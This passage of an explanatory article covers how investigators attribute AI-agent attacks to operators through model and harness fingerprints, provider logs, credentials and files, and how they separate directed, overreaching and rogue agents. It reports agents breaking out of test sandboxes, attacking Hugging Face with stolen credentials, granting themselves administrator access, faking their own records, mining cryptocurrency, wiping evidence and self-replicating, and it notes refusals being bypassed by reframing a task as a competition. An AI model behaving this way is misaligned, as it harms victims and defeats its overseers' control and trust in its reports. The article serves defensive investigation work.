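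On this basis, White and colleagues suggest that their method is enough to link scams into criminal networks. They reason that two agents with the same model and system prompt probably belong to the same organisation. That may often be true, but their experiment did not test it.

The study tested whether two conversations came from the same account, which the platform already knows. An investigator wants to learn whether two different accounts belong to one group, and the data has no pairs of accounts for which that answer is known. Some pairs labeled different may come from two accounts run by one group, in which case the test counted a correct link as a mistake. The labels also don't establish that an AI wrote the messages, since people working from a script could produce the same pattern.

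False links also add up as an investigator compares more accounts. Going by the more favourable thresholds in the appendix, a test that wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs of accounts would catch 23% of true matches with one conversation per account and 90% with 50. An investigator who compares a new account with 1,000 unrelated earlier ones should still expect about ten false links. Comparing all 1,000 with one another takes 499,500 comparisons and would produce about 5,000 false links. If those fell at random, and the investigator treated "A matches B" and "B matches C" as one network, nearly all 1,000 accounts would be wrongly grouped together.

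The method is still useful for deciding where to look. If it links two accounts and investigators then find that both ask victims to pay into the same bank account, the shared bank account is strong evidence that the same group runs both. Without such a record, the accounts could belong to two groups that got their prompt from the same place.

### Configurations that strangers share

CyberStrikeAI is an example of a configuration that anyone can obtain. It is an open-source tool that lets a language model direct more than 100 security programs, and it comes with predefined roles for the model to play. Its developer, who uses the name Ed1s0nZ and is based in China, first put the code on GitHub in November 2025. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for signs of attacks, reports in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that it saw 21 internet addresses running the tool between 20 January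 and 26 February 2026. Nine were in China, six were in Singapore, and the rest were in the United States, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. About a dozen companies hosted them.

One of those addresses had been used in a campaign against FortiGate firewalls. According to The Hacker News, the attacker, who probably spoke Russian, used Claude and DeepSeek to help compromise more than 600 of the devices in 55 countries. Team Cymru found signs that the tool's developer had dealings with organisations that work for the Chinese state, and it expects Chinese state-sponsored groups to adopt the tool. Those findings may well matter for later attacks, but an investigator who assumed that the FortiGate attacker came from the same country as the tool would probably have been wrong.

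The 21 addresses don't necessarily mean 21 operators, because one person can rent several servers and several people can share one. Team Cymru could also count only the copies it could see from outside. Still, 21 is a small number, and an investigator who identified CyberStrikeAI in February 2026 would have had a far shorter list of possible operators than one who had identified only the model. A shared configuration can be useful evidence while few people use it, but it becomes less useful as the tool spreads.

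*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) shows how a defender can identify which popular harness is behind an attack without seeing the attacker's machine. Its honeypot, a fake service meant to attract intruders, looks like a system for updating a company's computers. The honeypot's log deliberately exposes three credentials, each in a different format. Some harnesses hide part of anything that looks like a password before the model reads it. Hermes Agent hides two of the three credentials, OpenClaw hides a different two, and OpenCode and Claude Code hide none. The credential that the attacker tries to use therefore helps to identify the harness.

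The honeypot also delays one reply for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and invites the agent to check several computers to see whether the requests arrive together or one at a time. Together, these clues identified the right harness in 92% of runs. However, there were only four candidate harnesses, and Claude Code always ran with the same model, so its result may partly reflect the model.

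Pasquini and colleagues wrote their rules before the test attacks, using the default behaviour they found in the source code of about twenty harnesses. The method therefore works on an attacker nobody has seen before, but it can't single out an operator, because everyone who installs OpenClaw and leaves its settings alone gets the same defaults. The researchers describe their aim as working out what is attacking rather than who.

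A harness can even hide differences between models. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared ten coding agents by the order in which they searched, read, edited and tested code. A classifier attributed new recordings to the right agent 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. The same Claude 3.5 model had 42 recurring procedures in SWE-agent, a harness that leaves most decisions to the model, but only one in Agentless, which follows a fixed plan. The classifier recognised agents built on fixed plans almost perfectly, but anyone running the same plan would leave the same pattern.

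A configuration can be highly distinctive, meaning that a classifier rarely mistakes it for another, and still be very common. Published accuracy figures measure distinctiveness. The case against a particular operator depends on how many other people use the configuration, which no fingerprinting experiment measures.

Defaults also make the multiplication at the start of this section unreliable. Someone who installs a popular harness gets its instructions, tools, time limits and way of handling passwords in one step, so what looked like ten separate choices is really one. Multiplying the frequencies of those settings as though they were independent would make an ordinary set-up look almost unique.

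An investigator can guard against this by installing the likely harness with its default settings and comparing its behaviour with the agent's. If the default installation matches the agent as well as the suspect's does, the configuration is evidence only that the suspect is one of the harness's users. It is also worth searching public code sites for distinctive phrases from the agent's apparent instructions.

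Any differences that remain after those checks come from the operator's own work. They can greatly reduce the number of candidates, but they can also be hard to detect. For example, classifiers could barely distinguish light LoRA fine-tunes from the original model.

### The worked example, continued

After the model test, the investigator had 2,990 matching deployments on the platform, each with about a 1 in 3,150 chance of having sent the messages to the support desk. Suppose the investigator holds ten conversations with each deployment and compares them with the agent's messages. This configuration test identifies 90% of true matches and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are again invented, but they are close to those for White and colleagues' more favourable thresholds. Assume for now that only the source runs the agent's configuration.

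- The chance that the source passes both tests is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.
- The expected number of other deployments that pass both is 2,989 × 0.05, or about 149.5.

The second test gives much stronger evidence than the model test, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 compared with about 3.2. But about 150 deployments remain, and each of them, including the woman's if it is one of the 150, has only a 0.855 / 150.3 chance of having sent the messages, or about 1 in 176.

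The odds are different if other evidence has already shortened the list. When only 20 deployments were plausible sources, the model match left about a 1 in 7 chance that the woman was the source. A configuration match raises that to about 3 in 4, which would justify asking for her records but still leaves about a 1 in 4 chance that she is the wrong person.

Both calculations assume independence, meaning that the 5% false-positive rate still holds among deployments that have already passed the model test. It may not hold if the investigator measured it on deployments running all kinds of models. Many of those would have been easy to reject because they ran a different model, and the first test has removed nearly all of them. The deployments that are left mostly run Qwen and are harder to tell apart. If the true rate among them is 20%, about 600 deployments remain after the second test and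 the chance for each falls to 1 in 700.

The two tests may also rely on the same clue. If the model test counts a phrase the agent often uses as evidence for Qwen, and the configuration test counts the same phrase as evidence for a particular prompt, the investigator has used one piece of evidence twice. Investigators can fix both problems by measuring the second test's error rate on deployments that passed the first.

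The other assumption was that nobody else on the platform runs the agent's configuration. The next table relaxes it, keeping the original error rates.

| Deployments with the agent's configuration | Expected to pass both tests | Chance that one of them is the source | Chance with perfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1 in 176 | Certain |
| 20 | 166 | 1 in 194 | 1 in 20 |
| 300 | 392 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 300 |

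As with the model match, better tests help most when the configuration is rare. If 300 deployments on the platform run the default installation of one harness, even perfect tests leave 300 candidates.

### Marks that differ for each copy

A developer who licenses weights to a few customers can make each copy slightly different to tell them apart. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) do this in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* by training secret question-and-answer pairs into the model. A marked copy might answer "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for the official language of Germany. Although the paper's title calls this "fingerprinting", the pairs are planted marks.

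The answer must be unusual enough to identify the copy but sensible enough not to damage the model. Nasery and colleagues rank the possible next tokens by probability and set aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability. They then pick at random from the next three. They added 24,576 pairs to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters this way, with little loss in its benchmark scores.

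The developer makes copies traceable by giving each one a random selection of the pairs and recording who received which. If an unknown service seems to be running the model, the developer asks it the question from every pair. Each time the planted answer comes back, every copy containing that pair gets a point, and the copy with the most points is the likely source. Suppose there are 2,048 pairs and each copy has a 24.3% chance of containing any one of them. The right copy would score about 498 points, and any other copy would score about 121 because it shares roughly a quarter of the right copy's pairs.

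Customers can try to defeat this by pooling their copies, which researchers call collusion. Three customers could send every question to all three copies and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. But with these numbers, about 29 of the pairs would be in all three copies, so the copies would agree on those and the customers would give the planted answer. In Nasery and colleagues' simulation of three colluders among 2,048 copies, the developer almost always identified at least one of them when each copy contained at least about 500 pairs, but the method isn't guaranteed to identify all three.

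Further training can also erase fingerprint pairs. When Nasery and colleagues trained a model containing 8,192 pairs on a common instruction dataset, just over 60% of the pairs survived. Image generators are vulnerable to collusion too. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that combining marked copies can weaken the marks while the images remain good, and proposes designing the copies so that a combined model stops working.

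None of this helps with a model like Qwen3.6-27B, because everyone who downloads it gets the same files. If Alibaba had planted a mark, every copy would contain it. Such a mark could prove that a service runs the model, which is useful for enforcing a licence, but it couldn't distinguish one downloader from another.

A developer could in theory train a separate copy for every download. That would be expensive for millions of downloads, and it would break hash checks like DoorDash's. It would also stop working as soon as someone reposted their copy, since everyone who downloaded the repost would get a model with the reposter's mark.

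A leak has the same effect on a licensed copy. In early 2024, VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of one of the company's older models. A watermark unique to one customer can show whose copy leaked, but it also remains in the files that strangers download afterwards. An investigator who finds such a mark in an unknown agent's answers should therefore start with the customer who received that copy, and ask who else had the files when the agent was active.

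## Finding records that tie the activity to an operator

Two operators with identical configurations still rent different servers, log in at different times and get different replies from the model. Other people's computers record many of these events, and those records can distinguish the operators when a fingerprint can't. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a good example because the victim and the operator have both published detailed accounts of it.

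### How OpenAI found out that it was the operator

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent whose harness seemed to be based on one for security research. Although the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, it didn't know which model the agent used, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

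Network addresses would not have identified the operator either, because they would have led to another victim. The agent had worked from server space rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Forlini (2026) explains in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that this customer had left an unsecured program open to the internet and that the agent took it over.

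OpenAI had much of the missing evidence but didn't know it. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff linked it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.

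OpenAI's investigators then found that agents taking the test had been storing files in someone's account on an outside service, which the report calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials, such as passwords and access keys, among the files they had preserved from that account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

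*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) presents a similar timeline, based on an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. There too, OpenAI realised what had happened only when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned they already had been.

Each of the shared records could have had an innocent explanation. The key to the Organization 1 account had leaked publicly, so others could have used it. Two different thieves could have stolen the same credential. The hostname might have come from an outsider who had broken into OpenAI, or from an attacker who wanted to frame it. But two companies had independently found the same three things, and OpenAI's records of its agents' actions covered the same days. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of that.

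A fingerprint would have been little help, because outsiders had no samples of the internal research prototype that carried out most of the activity. OpenAI released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that month, so a match to it would have pointed to OpenAI's customers.

The link also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Its staff preserved the files before removing them from the outside account, contacted the victim and then admitted what they had found. An operator that wanted to hide its involvement could have deleted everything and kept quiet. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, and the hostname might have given the police a reason to demand OpenAI's records, but that would probably have taken much longer than a day.

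An operator's honest denial is weak evidence unless the operator has first searched its own records. On 17 July, OpenAI could have sincerely denied responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened. Yet an alert on 27 June had already led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using a shared server as a message board, and the staff had decided that the test could continue.

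### Five kinds of record

The records in the Hugging Face case are typical of what an investigator can hope to find. They fall into five groups, each held by different people.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can connect |
|---|---|---|
| Model logs | The company running the model | A piece of text and an account |
| Account and payment records | Cloud companies, sellers of domain names, banks | A server and a paying customer |
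| Credentials | The company that issued them, and anyone with a copy | A machine and a break-in, or two investigations |
| Hostnames and network addresses | The victim, hosting companies, internet providers | A connection and a machine |
| Files on a machine | The machine's owner or host, or the police after a seizure | A machine and the work somebody did on it |

An investigator usually needs several of them, because each covers only part of the distance between a message and a person.

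### Searching a model provider's logs

When an agent runs on a hosted model, the provider can search its logs for the agent's exact words. The logs record what the model wrote for a particular customer at a particular time, which is more specific than a fingerprint's description of what the model tends to write.

An exact match can be very strong evidence because a model rarely writes the same long passage twice. Suppose the model gives each token it picks a probability of one half, on average. The chance that a second customer with the same prompt would get the same 50 tokens, or about 40 words, is:

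(1/2)⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000

So even if thousands of customers use identical settings, a comment of that length will almost certainly be in only one account's log. But a short reply such as "Thanks for your help!" will be in many logs, and at a temperature of 0 the same prompt usually gives the same answer. Somebody may also have copied the text after it appeared online, so the investigator should check that the log entry is older than the post.

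OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) relies heavily on this kind of search. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces one result, in which posts by six accounts on X matched a batch of comments that a single ChatGPT account had generated. To readers on X, the posts appeared to come from six unrelated people who agreed. A fingerprint could at best have shown that all six used ChatGPT, which would have been weak evidence that they were connected.

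The logs also contain what the customer typed, which the agent's targets never see. In the same report, OpenAI describes a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men and probably run from Cambodia. Some of its workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". In another case, a small group of accounts drafted emails from a supposed consulting firm in Hong Kong. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China, whereas people in Hong Kong normally use traditional ones. They were also mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China, although they connected through VPNs, which hide a user's real network address.

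Inferences like these narrow down a location or an occupation, but they don't identify a person. They also depend on what the users chose to write. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

Registration details can give an investigator further evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups other companies were already tracking. In at least one case, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that was also reportedly used to send phishing messages. That address links the account to the attack, regardless of what the text looks like.

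Similar content is much weaker evidence than a shared address, because people often copy each other's images. In a case study of posts about tariffs, OpenAI found an X account that had posted a cartoon made with ChatGPT and had also shared images from an earlier covert campaign. The company judged that this was not enough to establish that the two operations were connected.

### Stolen keys and resold access

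A provider's log identifies an account, but the account may belong to one of the victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operations, disrupted by the company between December 2025 and August 2026, that involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. During their break-ins, they stole keys that companies use to pay for AI services. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to target other organisations, including a French retail chain.

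During those three weeks, anyone who asked which customer had sent the requests would have been given the name of a company the attackers had robbed. A sudden change in an account's behaviour is a useful warning. If a key normally used to summarise invoices starts being used to scan networks at night from a new address, someone other than the customer is probably using it.

Resold access causes a similar problem without any theft. The investigator has to get the exact text and time of a request from the model provider, then use them to find the matching record at the reseller, and possibly at a third company. Suppose each company independently has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of still having the record and agreeing to release it. The chance of getting the records from all three is then 0.8³, or about 51%.

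Even good provider records may lead only to an alias. Anthropic traced part of the ShinyHunters activity to a French speaker who went by "MeowSHA", "frkoo" and "blazespider". It linked a Russian espionage operation to a user called "JackPoterz" and considered its findings consistent with public reporting about Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. That is a weaker claim than attributing the operation to the group. Anthropic also warns that the skill shown in an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because anyone can download a capable harness.

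### When the operator runs the model

If an operator runs an open-weight model on their own machine, there may be no provider's log at all. For example, when Hugging Face's staff analysed the intrusion, they first tried hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers, and Hugging Face noted the advantage that none of the attacker's data left the company. Zhipu, which made the model, received no record of this work, and it would have had none to search if the attacker had used GLM-5.2 in the same way.

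A provider's records can also miss part of an operation. OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described the use of locally run models, mostly Chinese ones. OpenAI therefore had good records of the status reports, but not of any posts that other models may have written.

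Some people who use open weights pay a company to run the model for them, which leaves records with that company. An investigator can search those records in the usual way, but first has to identify the company. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, can't help when someone else is running the model.

A log search that finds nothing can still help identify the model. Detectors often mistake the writing of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, for Claude's. Suppose a text looks like Claude's but is equally likely to have come from Kimi, and Anthropic searches its logs and finds nothing. If the search would have found genuine Claude output 90% of the time, the odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of Kimi. The 90% is an invented figure and would be too high if the operator had edited the text, used Claude through another company, or waited until the logs had expired.

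### Accounts and payments

Somebody usually pays for the server an agent runs on, and the company that rents it out may have a name, an email address, a payment card and a list of logins. These are some of the best records available for an agent that runs on open weights, because its operator needs a machine even without a model provider.

Customer records can also lead to the wrong person, as they would have in the Hugging Face case. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the incident. The models used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. All four accounts belonged to other people, so even complete customer records from those services would have identified the account holders rather than the operator.

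Deliberate attackers do the same thing. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the attackers started with a single stolen developer key and gained full control of a victim's cloud account in about three hours. Anything they ran there would have appeared on the victim's bill.

Payments an attacker receives are sometimes more revealing than those the attacker makes, since an attacker who wants money has to receive it somewhere. Anthropic reports that one of the attackers claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies through their bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws, while also extorting the companies. If the claim is true, the bounty service should have a record of where it sent the money. The romance scammers asked their victims for bank transfers and payments to digital wallets, which also leave records. But criminals can pay other people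 to receive money for them, so the name on the receiving account may belong to another intermediary.

### Credentials

A stolen credential can connect a machine to a break-in because it is long, random and useless to most people. If a secret key from inside a victim's network turns up on a stranger's server, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The company that issued the key may also have a log of when it was used and from which addresses.

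How much a credential proves depends on how many other people had it. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where anyone could have copied them. Finding one of those on a server would show only that the server's operator had seen the dataset or a copy of it. A credential that the attacker took from an internal Hugging Face machine during the break-in would be far better evidence.

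Stolen credentials also spread quickly among attackers. OpenAI's agents posted theirs on the improvised message board, where agents working on separate tests picked them up and used them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a shared storage area and used it to give themselves administrator access to one of OpenAI's servers. The shared key was evidence of a connection between the two sets of agents, but it did not show that they were the same agents. Criminals sell each other stolen passwords, so two who use the same key may never have met.

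Two organisations that need to compare credentials without leaking them can compare cryptographic hashes instead. This is safe for long random keys but not for ordinary passwords, which somebody could guess and hash until one matched.

### Hostnames and network addresses

A victim's logs normally show the IP address each connection came from. The address leads to a hosting company or internet provider, which may be able to identify the customer using it at the time. The exact time is important because providers reassign addresses, and many customers can share one at the same time.

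*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is the original account of the campaign against FortiGate firewalls. It lists two addresses that the attacker used between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These helped other companies check their own logs for the same attacker. According to The Hacker News, Team Cymru started from one of them when it discovered that the attacker was using CyberStrikeAI. But neither address belonged to Amazon's cloud, so Amazon had no customer record of its own to look up.

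AWS did not name the attacker, but described a Russian-speaking attacker, probably an individual or a small group working for money, with no known connection to a state-sponsored group. An investigator would need the hosting companies' customer records to identify the attacker, and those records could contain a false name or a stolen card number.

Hostnames can be more informative than addresses because people choose them, and organisations often include their own names. An outsider is also unlikely to come across the name of an internal server by accident. This is why the OpenAI hostname was stronger evidence than the Modal address in the Hugging Face investigation. But anyone can type a hostname into a file, and an attacker who has read about the Hugging Face case could do so to make an intrusion look like a laboratory's accident. A hostname in the text of a file is therefore weaker evidence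 than a logged connection to the server.

### Files left on a machine

The best evidence in the FortiGate case came from a server that the attacker had carelessly left publicly accessible. On it, Amazon's researchers found the attacker's tools, attack plans, stolen configurations from victims' firewalls and the source code of custom programs. The notes were in Russian, which is the basis for the claim about the attacker's language.

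The researchers learned that the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers. The attacker used one for most of the planning and programming, and another for help moving around inside one victim's network. Once, the attacker submitted a complete map of that network, with addresses, machine names and working passwords, and asked for a plan to break into more of it.

That request is close to ideal for a log search because hardly anyone other than the attacker would send a list of one company's internal machines and passwords, whereas a general question about hacking might appear in thousands of accounts. An investigator with the file could ask both providers to search for it, and each could then check the registration and payment details of any matching account. A preserved file can therefore identify the model provider without matching the style of the text.

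Hugging Face also recovered some of the agent's logs from the hijacked server, which belonged to someone else, while stopping the attack, according to a passage from its technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Staff decrypted most of the agent's hidden instructions and compared the logs with records from their own systems, reconstructing about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. This comparison is important because an attacker who controls a machine can alter anything on it, including its logs.

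OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes work by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully faked part of the record, for example by making it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples they saw were small.

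OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate the record affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both findings could be true if the fakes changed the agent's transcript but not a separate log outside the agent's reach. Either way, an investigator should prefer a log that the agent could not edit.

METR's investigation also shows how much an outsider depends on the operator. OpenAI decided which dates were in scope, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published report. Three people worked at its offices for a total of six days and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR believes the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what the report notes. But it did not examine how OpenAI had traced the incident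 or check the claims in OpenAI's own report. The best independent support for OpenAI's description of the link is that Hugging Face had found the same account and hostname.

### The worked example, completed

After the model and configuration tests, about 150 of the platform's 10,000 deployments were still possible sources of the messages to the support desk. The woman's was one of them, with about a 1 in 176 chance of being the source. Suppose the agent had signed in to the support desk with a login stolen from an employee. The investigator gets a court order, and the platform searches the remaining deployments for that login and finds a copy on the woman's server.

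The true source might have deleted the login or encrypted it, so the investigator estimates that a search would find it there only half the time. An unrelated deployment would have a copy about once in 100,000 times. Both figures are invented. The likelihood ratio is:

0.5 / 0.00001 = 50,000

The earlier chance of 1 in 176 equals odds of 1 to 175. Multiplying those odds by 50,000 gives about 286 to 1, so the chance that her deployment sent the messages is 286 / 287, or about 99.7%.

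The credential provides most of the evidence tying the activity to an operator, but the fingerprints still help. The next table shows the result of finding the same login at different stages of the investigation.

| Evidence before the search | Chance before | Chance after finding the login |
|---|---|---|
| None, with 10,000 possible deployments | 1 in 10,000 | 83% |
| Model match | 1 in 3,150 | 94% |
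| Model and configuration match | 1 in 176 | 99.7% |

The two tests reduced the remaining doubt from about one in six to about one in 290. They also reduced the number of people whose servers the platform had to search from 10,000 to about 150, which matters a lot if a judge has to approve the search.

The least certain figure is the one in 100,000, because nobody can measure it directly and it depends on the login having stayed private. If the login had been circulating on a criminal forum and one unrelated deployment in 1,000 had a copy, the chance would be 74%. At one in 100, it would be 22%. The rate could also be higher among deployments with the agent's configuration than on the platform as a whole, for instance if a popular harness comes with a list of leaked passwords. Before relying on the result, the investigator should find out where else the login has appeared.

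If the search had found nothing on her server, the chance that she was the source would have fallen only to about 1 in 350. An empty result would not have cleared her, because a search of the true source's server had a one in two chance of finding nothing.

The 99.7% applies to her deployment, and she may not have been the only person using it. Rapid7 found signs of outsiders on more than half of the open Ollama servers it scanned. If the investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a stranger had taken over her server, the chance that she was operating the agent is about 0.997 × 0.9, or 90%. The platform's login records could resolve much of the doubt. A login from her home connection just before the agent started would suggest that she was operating it, especially if the login used a security key that she carries. If the only logins that week came from an address she had never used before,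 somebody else was probably operating the agent.

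## Deciding whether a rogue AI is behind the activity and what to do

The platform's search found the stolen login on the woman's server, so her deployment almost certainly sent the messages. The investigator still has to find out whether anybody wanted it to. There are three hypotheses:

- It is a directed agent, which does what a person tells it to. The woman, or a stranger who has taken over her server, gave it the stolen login and told it to write to the support desk.
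- It is an overreaching agent, which exceeds its task while running on machines that its operator controls. She asked it to get her a refund, and it found the login and used it without any instruction to do so. In most known cases of this kind, the operator is an organisation.
- It is a rogue AI, which nobody controls. It might be a copy that arrived from another hacked machine and runs on her server without her knowledge.

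The model's identity barely helps to choose between them. Qwen3.6-27B could power all three, so a match to it leaves their odds almost unchanged.

A match is a little more informative for some models. A match to an unreleased prototype suggests an overreaching agent, because the laboratory that made it is probably testing it and few others can run it. A match to a hosted model is slight evidence against a rogue AI that runs its own copy, since that would require stolen weights. A match to an open-weight model that fits on one rented chip provides no such evidence.

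Before looking at the evidence, an investigator should consider a rogue AI by far the least likely of the three. Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical in October 2026. People also suspect AI too readily. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary said a technology industry contact suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations instead pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

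### Agents that exceeded their task

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are the best-documented example of overreaching. They were supposed to solve hacking exercises inside a sealed test environment, and OpenAI describes the intrusion as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

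Sourbut uses this attack as a running example to distinguish breaking out from full escape. The agents broke out by getting past the restrictions on their environment and reaching the internet, but they did not fully escape because their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines. Hyperdimensional adds that they did not try to copy their weights or find other computers to run on, whereas an agent trying to survive a shutdown would have.

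ITWeb applies a stricter test from a March 2026 paper by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley. To be "self-sovereign", an agent must earn money, keep it in a wallet whose keys it holds, buy its own computing and replicate. The OpenAI agents did none of these things. They used other people's machines without permission, and somebody else paid for every machine they used.

The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should have to show that no copy is running elsewhere, although its author thinks a copy is unlikely. Logs of outgoing traffic could help, because even a mid-sized model such as Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and a laboratory should be able to notice an unexplained transfer of that size. This check would not work for an open-weight model, because an agent could download the public files onto its new machine.

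Alibaba's ROME, an open-source agent model built on Qwen3, is another case of overreaching, and it shows how easily investigators can mistake overreaching by an AI for a human attack. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the agent's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some like cryptocurrency mining.

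The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as badly configured network controls or an outside attacker. But the alerts continued, so the team compared their times with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code. In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that can let an outside computer past the firewall. It had also used chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the agent's tasks.

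Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes ROME's behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour, rather than a conscious choice to rebel. The team then tightened ROME's restrictions, which it could do because the agent was still running on the team's servers. An outsider who saw only the firewall alerts would have had good reason to suspect a criminal, because human intruders also mine cryptocurrency and open tunnels.

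Overreaching agents can also hide what they did. According to Fortune (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents it was testing, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos model, had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. To a victim, this would look like the work of a careful criminal, even though a government body was running the agents.

### The critics of "rogue"

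Several critics say these incidents were failures of security or management, and that "rogue" is misleading. Vishal Misra of Columbia University says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that OpenAI's agents did what their training had taught them to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face hack negligence. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word lets companies avoid responsibility. Higgins was writing about later reports that OpenAI agents had entered Australian and US government databases, though it wasn't clear that anything had restricted them from doing so.

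The critics are right that an organisation is responsible for the result when it gives an agent a task and a computer, and that calling the agent rogue can hide this. But how far an agent departed from its instructions varies by case.

A critic quoted by Fortune says that Anthropic's agents did exactly what people told them to do, which fits the facts fairly well. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional companies, some of which happened to share names with real ones. A testing partner had accidentally given the models internet access, and they broke into the real companies, as Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* explains.

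The same claim is too strong for OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says one agent found a way around the network controls that had stopped it from reaching the internet. ITWeb reports that some agents said the attack was outside their brief but joined in anyway, while a few refused. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hindustan Times, considers the episode a significant loss of control because the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing. An investigator can accept both poor security and an agent that exceeded its task as explanations without concluding that nobody was in charge.

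### Palisade's replication experiment

To escape fully, an agent would have to get a working copy of itself onto a machine its operator doesn't control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the security research group Palisade Research, tested whether models can do this. The researchers prompted each agent to break into a named server, find the login details and install a working copy of a model and its harness there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

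| Model doing the hacking | Runs it refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |

The bottom two models date from 2025, so models improved a lot within a year, and those released since the experiment may well do better. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. If refusals are counted as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% of its runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 27%, but the researchers could get around some of Qwen's refusals by describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

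The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT have no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. If a Claude agent did this, the copies would have Qwen's fingerprint, and even a perfect match would not show that Claude had installed them.

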